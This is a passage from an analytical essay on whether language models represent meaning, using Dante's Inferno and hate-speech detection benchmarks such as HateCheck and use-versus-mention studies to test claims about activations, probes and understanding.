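These averages hardly justify the post's conclusion that the model organises its thoughts "by meaning, not by language". Translations score only 0.011 higher than sentences that share just a language, and both score well above pairs that share neither language nor content. The scores are also suspiciously high for centred vectors. If 64 vectors are equally long after their mean is subtracted, the average similarity between them must be −1/63. The published scores average about 0.84, so either the vectors were not centred or a few unusually long ones dominated the mean that was subtracted. The order of the curves in the middle layers is more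 informative than the scores, but it rests on only eight sentences and their translations, and nobody appears to have reviewed the post.

The best guess is that the representation of Dante's line is closer to that of Petrarch's in the first and last layers, and closer to that of Longfellow's translation in the middle layers. Testing this with Dante's line would not be very convincing, because the original and its translation appear side by side in many books and web pages, so a model could associate them without connecting their meanings. An obscure line by a minor fourteenth-century poet, with a new, unpublished translation, would make a fairer test.

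A single score also doesn't show how the lines are alike. Longfellow's translation keeps most of Dante's meaning but not his language. Petrarch's line is in much the same literary Tuscan and also has eleven syllables, but is about something else. A reader who knows both poets would notice both resemblances, and a model that understood the poems would presumably need to track both.

### Separating grammar from meaning

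*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) separates, to some extent, resemblances in grammar from resemblances in meaning in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. The study used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". It also used paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care".

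For each sentence, the researchers averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same grammatical pattern. The different meanings of those sentences should largely cancel out, leaving the grammar. The researchers also averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which should leave the meaning. Then they removed the part of the sentence's own vector that points in the direction of one of these averages. In the example with two numbers, removing the part of (10, 1) that points along (10, 0) leaves (0, 1).

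Two tests measured the effect. In one, a simple classifier had to identify a sentence's grammatical pattern from its vector. In the other, Acevedo and colleagues checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to it by cosine similarity. The table gives the success rate in the best layer.

| Part removed from the vector | Grammatical pattern identified | Paraphrase among the closest three |
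|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning of a random sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Grammar of a random sentence | 81% | 85% |

Removing the meaning left the grammar intact, and removing the grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find. A model that represented only the form of a sentence would be unlikely to give this result, because the average that mattered for English paraphrases came entirely from translations into other languages. Meaning was also most prominent in the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues found their hub, while grammar was prominent in all layers.

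The separation is only partial, however. Acevedo and colleagues also measured similarity by checking whether the same sentences are neighbours in both sets of vectors, and on this measure removing the grammar did make paraphrases less alike. The averages for grammar and meaning together accounted for at most about 40 per cent of a vector's squared length. The study also used only sentences of ten words or fewer.

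Somebody could use the same method on Dante by averaging the vectors for many unrelated lines of old Italian verse. Subtracting that average from the vector for his line should move it further from Petrarch, but if the model represents the line's meaning, the vector should stay close to the one for Longfellow's translation. Acevedo and colleagues did not change any activations while the model was producing text, so their results show that the vectors contain information about meaning, but not whether the model uses it.

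### What a word counter can do

Like a hash function, a program that only counts words can distinguish Dante from abuse. It could give 2 points to *vermin*, 1 to *drive*, −1 each to *cammin* and *vita*, and 0 to every other word, then label any passage with a positive total as abuse. Dante's line would score −2 and the hateful sentence 3. Such programs can learn their points from labelled examples. If all the examples of abuse were in English and all the harmless ones came from Dante, a program might simply learn to give points to English words. It would label every example correctly, but it would also label Longfellow's English translation of Dante as abuse.

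Researchers often look for information in a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property of a text from the model's activations. A probe for abuse can work the same way as the word counter. The work on injectivity showed that the words of a text can be recovered from the activations, so a probe may learn to recognise *vermin*, or merely that the text is in English.

In information theory, mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a collection is half lines by Dante and half abusive sentences, a person who draws one at random starts with one bit of uncertainty about which kind it is. Anything that always reveals the answer removes that bit, whether it is an insult, an Italian spelling or a difference in the activations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can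 have high mutual information with something and still have no state that represents it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them as a record of it.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between information and representation. It defines information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so information, unlike a representation, cannot be false. A rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, but it is natural to say that only the thermometer has the function of representing the temperature.

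A probe that does well on new examples may still not be detecting what it was trained to detect. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character in a dialogue had, including emotions that the character hid or never expressed. On dialogues held out of training, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that produced the strongest response had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the dialogues, which a model had written on request.

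### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of a text. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

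A probe that succeeds on new examples is enough for the information criterion. Testing for use requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations. The researcher reduces the information about one property, changes the information about other properties as little as possible, and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children", a model gives *is* a probability of 99 per cent and *are* 1 per cent. If the activations represent the subject as singular and the researcher removes that information, the probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. If the model instead gave *was* 99 per cent and *were* 1 per cent, that change would be no evidence that it uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

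The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that it has classified *waltzes* as a verb. The researcher changes the model's activations so that probes identify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the researcher's suspicion.

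The same tests could be applied to a model that has to decide whether a text attacks a group of people.

| Criterion | What a researcher would look for |
|---|---|
| Information | A probe recognises attacks in new texts, including texts with other wording and in other languages |
| Use | With the information reduced and the words left intact, the model becomes unsure whether the hateful sentence is an attack |
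| Misrepresentation | The model wrongly labels Longfellow's line as an attack, and correcting the activations corrects the answer |

Although the word counter might seem to pass as well, there is no reason to say that it represents abuse, because its response to certain words explains everything it does. Its total carries information about abuse, the program uses the total, and the total is wrong about Longfellow if the program has learned to penalise English. But a researcher cannot reduce the counter's information about abuse and leave its information about words intact, because information about words is all it has. The two explanations may be harder to separate in a language model. Harding accepts that when two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no definite answer about which one a state represents. The remedy she mentions is to experiment on examples that have only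 one of the properties.

Not everybody accepts all three criteria, and Harding herself calls them building blocks for a theory of representation rather than strict conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees almost entirely with her about information and largely about use, but drops misrepresentation. Harding includes that criterion because misrepresentation should explain a model's failures just as correct representation explains its successes. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone. The criterion is still useful here because it excludes mere traces like the tree ring, even though a model could represent a sentence correctly as an attack and still give a bad answer for another reason.

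### Rhymes chosen before the line

The best-known intervention on poetry comes from Anthropic's March 2025 report on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They had guessed that it would write the line word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end.

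When the researchers suppressed the feature for *rabbit*, the model tended to end the line with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". It also changed the earlier words of the line, dropping "like a" because that comparison suits a rabbit but not a habit. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected the feature for *rabbit* or for *green*, and the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, even where it did not rhyme. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always choose the rhyme in advance, or the method may miss some of the features.

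Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion weights with a simpler method. They collected 1,050 first lines in ten groups by rhyme. To shift a model from rhymes with *sick* to rhymes with *pain*, for example, they subtracted the average activations for the *sick* lines from the average for the *pain* lines. They added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token at the end of the first line. Then they had the model write the second line 1,000 times for each pair of rhymes.

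In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without the change. Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After a shift towards words ending in *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also took second lines that the models had written without any intervention, removed the last word, and asked each model to complete them without the first line. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in a line already make its rhyme more likely.

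These experiments satisfy the criterion of use much better than a probe can, because a change at one token alters words several tokens later in the predicted direction. But a program that only matched the sounds of word endings could choose a rhyme in advance without any grasp of what the poem says. The word *like* before *rabbit* is better evidence of sensitivity to content, since the model has to find a phrase that a rabbit fits. The same is true of Maar and colleagues' experiments with questions. Intervening at the question mark could change the answer to another noun, and the words before it, such as *a* or *an*, changed to match.

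### One digit in a dose of Tylenol

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for states connected with emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, the same centring as in the example with two numbers. They also removed the directions in which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors for fear and anxiety were close together, and those for joy and sadness had negative cosine similarity.

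Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this arrangement surprising, since even simple word embeddings might produce it. It would also be consistent with refined word counting. So they tested prompts with almost the same wording. In one example, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by only one digit in the dose, which is 1,000 milligrams in one and 8,000, a dangerous amount, in the other. In the early layers, the emotion vectors showed no clear difference between the versions. In the later layers, the vector for *terrified* was more active in the dangerous version, with the largest difference just before the model's reply.

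A word counter that gave points to cheerful phrases such as "really great" and "pain is gone" would have given both versions the same score. A checksum would have told them apart, but it would not have placed the dangerous version closer to stories about terrified people. The model had to combine the number with the name of the drug, and the result fits what an overdose means for the person taking it.

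In other prompts, a person says they are or are not feeling a certain emotion. Early layers respond to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the response to the negated version has dropped almost to zero. In another pair of prompts, a user says that the marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a lively anniversary party. The late layers continued to differ while the model processed the description of the party, even though it was identical in both prompts.

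To find out whether the model uses these states, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and had it choose between two at a time. They converted the choices into ratings on the scale used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2,465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" was rated 583. Activities that activated the vector for *blissful* tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the vector for *hostile* tended to get lower ones (−0.74).

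The researchers added one of the vectors while the model processed half of the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding *blissful* raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then be chosen 77 per cent of the time. Adding *hostile* lowered the rating by 303 points, which reduces an even chance to about 15 per cent. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated most strongly with the model's original choices also had the largest effects (a correlation of 0.85).

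The added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, so they probably disturbed other information too, and they hardly met Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged. Still, disturbance alone would not explain why *blissful* raised the ratings and *hostile* lowered them, so the evidence for use is fairly strong. Nobody in the study tried to correct a mistaken reply by correcting the state behind it, so the criterion of misrepresentation remains untested here.

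Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not imply that the model feels anything, and Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether the results reveal anything about emotion in brains. These caveats have limited bearing on the argument about Dante, because step 3 concerns content rather than feeling.

### From emotion to hate speech

A state for hostility differs from a state for hate speech, since a pamphlet can calmly recommend driving out a minority and a football supporter can be furious without attacking any group. In one transcript from the emotion study that comes closer to hate speech, a user asks for ways to get young people with low incomes to spend more on a game of chance, and the vector for anger is active while the model identifies whom the request would harm. But the researchers found this transcript by searching for those with the strongest activation, so it illustrates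 the result but adds little evidence for it.

A better experiment would follow the design of the Tylenol prompts. Replacing the name of the minority with *rats* in the hateful sentence would keep almost all the wording but make the sentence about pest control. A state that represented an attack on people should be active for the original, inactive for the version about rats, and active for an attack that avoids the word *vermin*. Changing that state should change whether the model classifies a text as an attack, without changing its other answers about the text.

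If a model passed such a test, high cosine similarity between its raw activations for Dante's line and the hateful sentence would not be a reason to doubt the result. Low similarity would not outweigh a failure, because the word counter and the checksum also give different results for the two passages.

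## Cases where hateful wording and hateful meaning come apart

The first line of the *Inferno* has been the harmless example so far because it attacks nobody. But a text can be both poetic and hateful, and some readers have found hatred later in the poem. Canto 28 is a much harder test because educated people disagree about how hateful it is.

### Muhammad in the ninth ditch

In canto 28, Dante and his guide Virgil look into a ditch of hell where people who sowed discord walk in a circle. A devil slashes them with a sword each time they pass, and their wounds close before they reach him again. Muhammad's body hangs open from the chin to "where we fart" (translation from World of Dante, *Inferno Canto 28*), and his bowels dangle between his legs. He pulls his chest apart and tells Dante to look. Ali, his cousin and son-in-law, walks ahead of him in tears, his face split from chin to forelock.

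The punishments copy the sins. The poet Bertran de Born, whom Dante blames for turning a prince against his father, Henry II of England, carries his own severed head like a lantern and calls this the *contrapasso*, or counter-penalty. Muhammad's body is split because Dante thought he had divided the Church. Moudarres's *Beheading the Son* explains why Dante put him here and not among the heretics, who appear much earlier in the poem. Medieval theologians treated heresy as a sin against faith and schism as a sin against charity, the love that was supposed to hold the Church together. Thomas Aquinas considered heresy worse, but Dante treated schism as worse. The filth also has a precedent in Peter the Venerable and Riccoldo da Montecroce, two leading Christian polemicists who had used images of excrement to describe Islam as a collection of ancient heresies.

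A reader who knew only the vocabulary would find wounds, entrails, excrement and the name of a prophet, and might take the passage for a threat, abuse or a report of a battle. To understand what Dante is doing, a reader has to know that he was an early fourteenth-century Christian, that many Christians then regarded Islam as a breakaway from their Church, and that the poem gives a long series of sinners punishments that fit their sins.

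This knowledge explains the passage but doesn't clear it of hatred. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for moderation software, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The canto is a borderline case under that definition. Dante abuses two individuals, and the other four sinners he names in the ditch are not Muslims. But he condemns Muhammad because of Islam itself, so the accusation seems to extend to everyone who follows it.

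### The call to remove the poem from schools

According to the Mail & Guardian's *Italian NGO calls Dante's Divine Comedy offensive* (2012), the Italian human rights group Gherush92, which advises United Nations bodies, called in March 2012 for schools to drop the *Divine Comedy*, whose first part is the *Inferno*, or at least to use it with more caution. The group said young people lack the "filters" to understand the poem in context. Its president, Valentina Sereni, denied that she wanted censorship and asked for a clear acknowledgement that the poem has racist, Islamophobic and antisemitic content.

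According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, the group complained that schools present the poem without any critical comment on antisemitism, and it singled out canto 34, where Lucifer chews the traitor Judas for ever. It argued that Italian speakers connect the name *Giuda* with *giudeo*, an old word for a Jew that dictionaries also record as an insult for a greedy or treacherous person, and that this insult extends to all Jews. Lucifer also chews the Romans Brutus and Cassius, so Dante does not reserve this punishment for Jews, and the group's complaint is about what the name suggests to readers.

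The poet and critic Maurizio Cucchi called the group's statements ridiculous given how much people gain from reading the poem. The literary historian Giulio Ferroni complained of political correctness and a lack of historical sense, though he allowed that editors could add a few more notes. Fighera (2012), in *La Commedia parla all'uomo moderno*, replied that the poem exists in every language, even Arabic, and that people value it everywhere. That reply goes too far, since a publication of Tuscany's regional council reports Professor Salah Kamal Hassan Mohammad as saying that some Islamic countries have left canto 28 untranslated or banned the whole poem.

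Project Syndicate's *Defending Dante*, which gives the fullest argument against Gherush92, notes that Dante scholars and the gay rights organisation Gaynet also opposed the group. It says that Gherush92 judges the poem by how present-day readers react, whereas studying Dante's words, audience and period can recover much of what he meant. It concludes that his views on Islam, Judaism and homosexuality are "beyond the judgement of contemporary moral standards". The premises are persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a reader can work out exactly what Dante meant and still think it cruel.

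The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Ferroni's extra notes would partly provide the caution that Gherush92 had offered as an alternative, and Sereni could accept everything Moudarres says about schism. The question returned in May 2024, when two pupils were excused from studying the poem (ANSA, *Row after two Muslim students exempted from studying Dante*, 2024). According to Il Sole 24 Ore, a teacher in Treviso had made the decision without telling the headmistress, and the education minister sent inspectors.

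### A ballad without insults

Other verse is more plainly hateful. In "Sir Hugh, or the Jew's Daughter", a ballad in Francis James Child's nineteenth-century collection of English and Scottish ballads, a boy's ball lands on a Jewish family's property, and the family's daughter tempts him inside with an apple and kills him. The story goes back to the death of a boy called Hugh in Lincoln in 1255, after which Henry III had nineteen Jews executed on a false charge of ritual murder.

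The ballad conveys hatred without slurs, in simple and often tender language, by suggesting that Jews murder Christian children. Someone looking only for insults would probably find nothing wrong with it, but might be alarmed at once by the gore in canto 28. In some later versions the murderer is simply a lady, which removes the accusation against Jews even though almost all the wording can stay the same.

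In *Understanding literature is better than just calling it names*, Walsh compares the attack on Dante with a ban on Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*. Genre affects what a hateful line means. In the play, characters whom the audience can judge voice some of the contempt for Shylock, whereas a line in a ballad usually belongs to the story the singer is telling.

### Four ways to mislead a reader of words

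Simpler examples let us look at each difficulty separately. Suppose a minority is called the Lakelanders, and "mudfoot" is an old insult for them. Much like the earlier word counter, a program looks for known insults or for hostile words near a group's name.

| Kind of text | Example | Program's answer | What the writer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | He called Lakelanders vermin, and he should apologise | Hateful | An objection to the insult |
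| Reclaimed slur | Happy birthday from one old mudfoot to another | Hateful | Affection between two Lakelanders |
| Negation | Lakelanders are not vermin | Hateful | A rejection of the insult |
| Hatred without a slur | So a Lakelander will be teaching our children. Wonderful | Harmless | Contempt, if the praise is sarcastic |

The first example depends on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A person who calls Lakelanders vermin uses the word, while a person who reports or criticises that statement mentions it. Much counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hateful posts, has to mention what it opposes. Quotation marks can show that a word is only being mentioned, but people often leave them out online.

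Somebody might also post Dante's lines about Muhammad under a photograph of a burnt-out mosque and add that the poet had the right idea. The lines would be the same as in a lecture handout, but the post would use them to celebrate an attack on Muslims. A reader needs to know why the lines are being quoted, which can't be learned from the lines alone.

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends largely on who is speaking. The birthday greeting is friendly between two Lakelanders and probably insulting from an outsider. Like the word *gift* on its own, the greeting doesn't contain enough information for a model or a person to tell which is meant. Reclaimed words also differ between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten languages, leaves them out because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

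Negation is a fairer test because the sentence contains all the necessary information. Any competent reader can see that "Lakelanders are not vermin" denies the insult, without knowing who wrote it. A system that confuses the sentence with its opposite has missed that denial.

Hatred without a slur often requires the most background knowledge to recognise. In *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*, a Brazilian fact-checker describes a hoax claiming that Joe Biden had put an LGBTQI+ person in charge of education. He says homophobic groups write something like "this is the kind of person who will take care of our children" rather than that such people should die, and he can imagine the tone of voice. A parent could write nearly the same sentence to praise a teacher.

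### HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues wrote separate tests for difficulties like these. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research and wrote short English texts for 29 kinds of case. Eighteen kinds are hateful, and the other eleven are harmless but resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Five trained people judged each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the text and any others made from the same template. Mistakes on the remaining 3,728 texts are therefore hard to excuse as differences of opinion.

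The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two commercial systems of the time, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

| Kind of text | Correct label | Number of texts | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dehumanising statement | Hateful | 140 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit insult to a group | Hateful | 140 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 133 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
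| Hateful statement quoted to denounce it | Harmless | 173 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 81 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral statement naming a group | Harmless | 126 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

Perspective got only 5 of the 133 negated statements right (3.8 per cent). Random guessing would have got about 66 right. Perspective did much worse apparently because words like "no" and "not" made hardly any difference to its answers. Two research models based on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, did little better, at 12.8 and 12.0 per cent.

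Perspective seems to have responded to the combination of a protected group and hostile language, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed the meaning. It was not reacting to the group's name alone, since it accepted most neutral statements about the same groups. It also accepted 95.4 per cent of hostile remarks about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower.

SiftNinja's high score on negation doesn't show that it understood negation. It missed nearly all the openly hateful texts, and a program that labelled everything harmless would score 100 per cent on the harmless ones. SiftNinja did flag half of the hateful texts containing slurs and over 80 per cent of the reclaimed slurs, which suggests that it responded mainly to particular words.

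### Use and mention in 2024

Four years later, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether newer models could tell hateful statements from replies written by human experts to oppose them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it, the model mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies.

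They also asked each system whether the texts were hate speech. A system that could not tell hateful statements from the replies would flag about the same share of both, so the difference between the two shares is more informative than either share alone.

| System | Hateful statements flagged | Replies flagged | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 22.2% | 24.4% | −2.2 |
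| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 66.7% | 21.1% | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8% | 11.1% | 66.7 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 8.9% | 71.1 |

ToxiGen HateBERT, a small model trained to detect hate, did no better than chance. GPT-4 did much better but missed a fifth of the hateful statements. Judging by the percentages, there were 90 hateful statements and 90 replies, so GPT-4 wrongly flagged eight replies.

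The errors also varied with the group being defended. In a separate breakdown, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the replies defending Jews but only 0.8 per cent of those defending migrants. Gligorić and colleagues infer that merely mentioning some groups makes a model more likely to flag a reply. That is plausible, but the replies may also have differed in other ways. Their evidence on quotation marks is weaker. GPT-4 flagged 29 per cent of the replies with quotation marks and 7 per cent of those without, but the 29 per cent appears to be two replies out of seven.

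The researchers changed GPT-4's instructions to explain the difference between use and mention, give examples and ask for step-by-step reasoning. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 per cent. The model's weights had not changed, so it already had most of the ability to make the distinction, but did not reliably apply it when asked for a quick verdict.

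This doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed the meaning of the texts, because a system could separate many of the pairs by tone. A calm reply that begins "The charge that" differs in style from the abuse it answers, and across the datasets each pair shared a run of only 3.4 words on average. HateCheck's contrasts are stricter because they change as little of the wording as possible.

### Newer models and human labels

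Companies have since replaced the systems these figures describe. *Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2025) examined how seven later or better-known models react to hate speech rather than how they label it. The models (LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Vicuna, Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro) all date from 2024 or earlier. The study's qualitative analysis included hatred expressed in politically correct language. A model that objects to a polite argument for driving out the Lakelanders can't be reacting to a slur. It may still be reacting to the topic, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, and Piot and Parapar discuss such training as a way to stop models from producing hate. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a reply that identifies the hateful meaning of the argument.

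Newer evaluations include stronger models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 with instructions but no examples, alongside Perspective and models built for languages such as Arabic, Turkish and Tamil. It uses Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is the closest to the paper's definition of hate speech. The choice of score affects the error rates. In the data of Gligorić and colleagues, "identity attack" wrongly flagged 21.1 per cent of the replies and missed 33.3 per cent of the hateful statements, while "insult" wrongly flagged only 4.4 per cent of the replies but missed 61.1 per cent of the hateful statements. Some apparent errors are therefore differences over what the system is supposed to detect.

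In 2026 a group of postgraduate students labelled posts from HateXplain and compared their labels with those of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. HateXplain is a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, in which three paid crowd workers had labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful. *Qualitative analysis* discusses the posts that caused the most disagreement. These posts show what kinds of mistake can happen, but they can't give an overall error rate because they were chosen for disagreement.

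Claude and Grok called several posts offensive that the students considered normal. In one, someone complains in coarse language about taking out knotless braids, a hairstyle associated with Black women. The students concluded from the hairstyle that the writer was Black and joking about herself. The models had the same clue but apparently gave more weight to the coarse words. The students may well be right, but they too inferred the writer's identity from the wording, and nobody checked with her. "Offensive" is also a vague label, since a joke among friends can contain words that offend other people.

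In another post, the writer accuses someone of having worked with neo-Nazis on a documentary. Both students and two of the three crowd workers called the post normal, but Grok labelled it hate speech against Jews. This looks like a confusion of mention with use, because the post treats working with neo-Nazis as shameful.

In a third post, the writer complains that society has taught young white people to blame whites for all the evil in the world, and ends by sarcastically calling white people "demonic". All five people labelled the post normal, but both models labelled it hate speech against white people. The students think the models reacted to the topic. The sarcasm suggests, more specifically, that the models mistook an insult the writer attributes to other people for the writer's own opinion.

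The models were sometimes more lenient than people. Both called a post opposing feminism normal, while one student and one crowd worker called it offensive and another crowd worker called it hate speech. People also disagreed on clearer cases. In one post, someone regretted that a 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville had led to only one death, and used a slur for Black victims of police violence. The students called it hate speech, but all three crowd workers called it normal, perhaps because they did not know the slur or what had happened at the rally. The labels were reversed for another post, which contained two ethnic slurs that the students admit they may have overlooked.

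### What pattern of errors would settle it

Step 2 of the argument claims that content never affects a model's processing. These mistakes show only that some systems relied on surface cues in particular cases. The crowd workers who missed the point of the Charlottesville post presumably understood many other posts. A single mistake could occur whether or not content affects processing, so it is more useful to change a text in controlled ways and see which changes affect the answer.

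| Change to the text | If the system relies on surface cues | If it follows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Add "not" to a hateful claim | It still calls the text hateful | It calls the text harmless |
| Replace the insults with polite words, keeping the accusation | It stops objecting | It still objects |
| Translate the text | Its answer depends on which words it knows as insults in the new language | Its answer stays much the same |
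| Add who is speaking, to whom and why | Its answer hardly changes | Its answer changes when the new information changes the meaning |

Perspective's 2020 result on negation fits the middle column very well. GPT-4's 2024 results fit the last column better, because it flagged hateful statements far more often than the replies to them, and it improved when the instructions explained the distinction. But its different error rates for replies about Jews and about migrants suggest that it also relied on surface cues. A model may respond to content in most texts and rely on familiar words in some.

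If a system's errors are concentrated on sentences like "Lakelanders are not vermin", which people agree about, it is probably missing the meaning. If they are concentrated on reclaimed slurs from unknown speakers, or on posts that human readers also disagree about, the text may not contain enough information. A researcher could check this by asking many people to label each post without context, then asking them again after telling them who wrote it. If the system, given the same information, changed its answers on the same posts and in the same direction as they did, its earlier mistakes on those posts would be weak evidence that it is blind to content.

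Canto 28 would suit such an experiment. A researcher could give a model the lines about Muhammad twice, once in a handout for a class on medieval Christianity and once under the photograph of the burnt-out mosque, with a neutral comment such as "Inferno, canto 28" in place of the approving one. Neither text would then contain a modern insult. A model that objected to both, or to neither, would be responding to the lines alone. If it objected only to the second, the researcher would still have to check that the photograph by itself did not trigger the objection, for instance by putting the first line of the *Inferno* under it instead.

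## What understanding a text requires

According to step 3 of the argument, a system does not understand content if content makes no difference to its processing. Few people would reject this outright, but what it means depends on what understanding is, which philosophers disagree about. Perhaps a reader understands a text by seeing how the things in it are connected. Perhaps the reader's words must also have some link with the world outside the text. Or perhaps nobody really understands Dante, or a call to drive out a minority, without feeling something.

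### Seeing how things are connected

Many philosophers think of understanding as grasping connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find the idea in Wittgenstein, who described understanding as "seeing connections", and in much recent work on knowledge. Someone who memorises many facts about a subject without seeing how one explains another will not know what to do with a new case.

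A reader who grasps the connections in Dante's first line can work out that the speaker is about 35, since the Bible puts the human lifespan at seventy years. She can explain that the path stands for a life, paraphrase the line for a child and suggest why Dante wrote "our life" rather than "my life". A reader who grasps the hateful sentence can tell that its writer would not want a doctor from the minority, that "vermin" hints at killing as well as expulsion, and that replacing it with "parasites" would not make the sentence any kinder.

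Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, which suits this account. It holds that the meaning of a concept depends mainly on its relations to other concepts. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. People can recognise all of these as stamps although they have never considered them before, so the meaning of the word can't come from a list of the stamps they know. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. When credit cards appeared, nobody needed a new definition of "stamp" to see that they could buy stamps with one.

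The theory works well for the *Inferno*. No reader has seen the ditch in canto 28, and most don't believe it exists. They understand it through its relations to the sin it punishes, the devil with the sword and the rest of Dante's hell. Piantadosi and Hill make the same point with a perpetual motion machine, which people can think about even though one could never exist.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity because gravity produces that movement. They also mention a mathematical result that a record of one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a changing system with several quantities. These comparisons show that a limited record can contain a lot of information about what produced it, but they don't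 show how much information text contains about people's concepts. Piantadosi and Hill consider this an empirical question, and think that models' success at tasks involving related concepts has partly answered it.

If what a model's states mean depends on how they relate to one another, researchers can determine their meaning only by examining those relations, not from the model's architecture, training data or training goal. The use of the same arithmetic for Dante and hate speech is a fact about the architecture, so on this theory it has no bearing on whether the model understands either passage.

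A test of this kind of understanding needs a case that the model can't have read about. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały invented a world of intelligent flat shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the ruling council more easily, though no shape chooses its number of angles. Asghari and Biały asked seven models how the philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick would make this world just. Rawls accepted inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefited most. Nozick accepted any inequality that arose without violating anyone's rights. Asghari and Biały marked the answers much as they would students' essays, for recalling the theories, applying them and reflecting on the result. One model did very well, while others gave confused or generic answers. The models date from 2024, and Asghari and Biały deny that language models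 "understand meaning".

One could test a model's understanding of Dante by asking it to apply *contrapasso* to a sin he never heard of, such as sending junk mail. A good answer might have the sinner open envelopes for ever in search of the one letter addressed to him. A model that had only memorised notes on the poem would be more likely to suggest a generic punishment, such as fire.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

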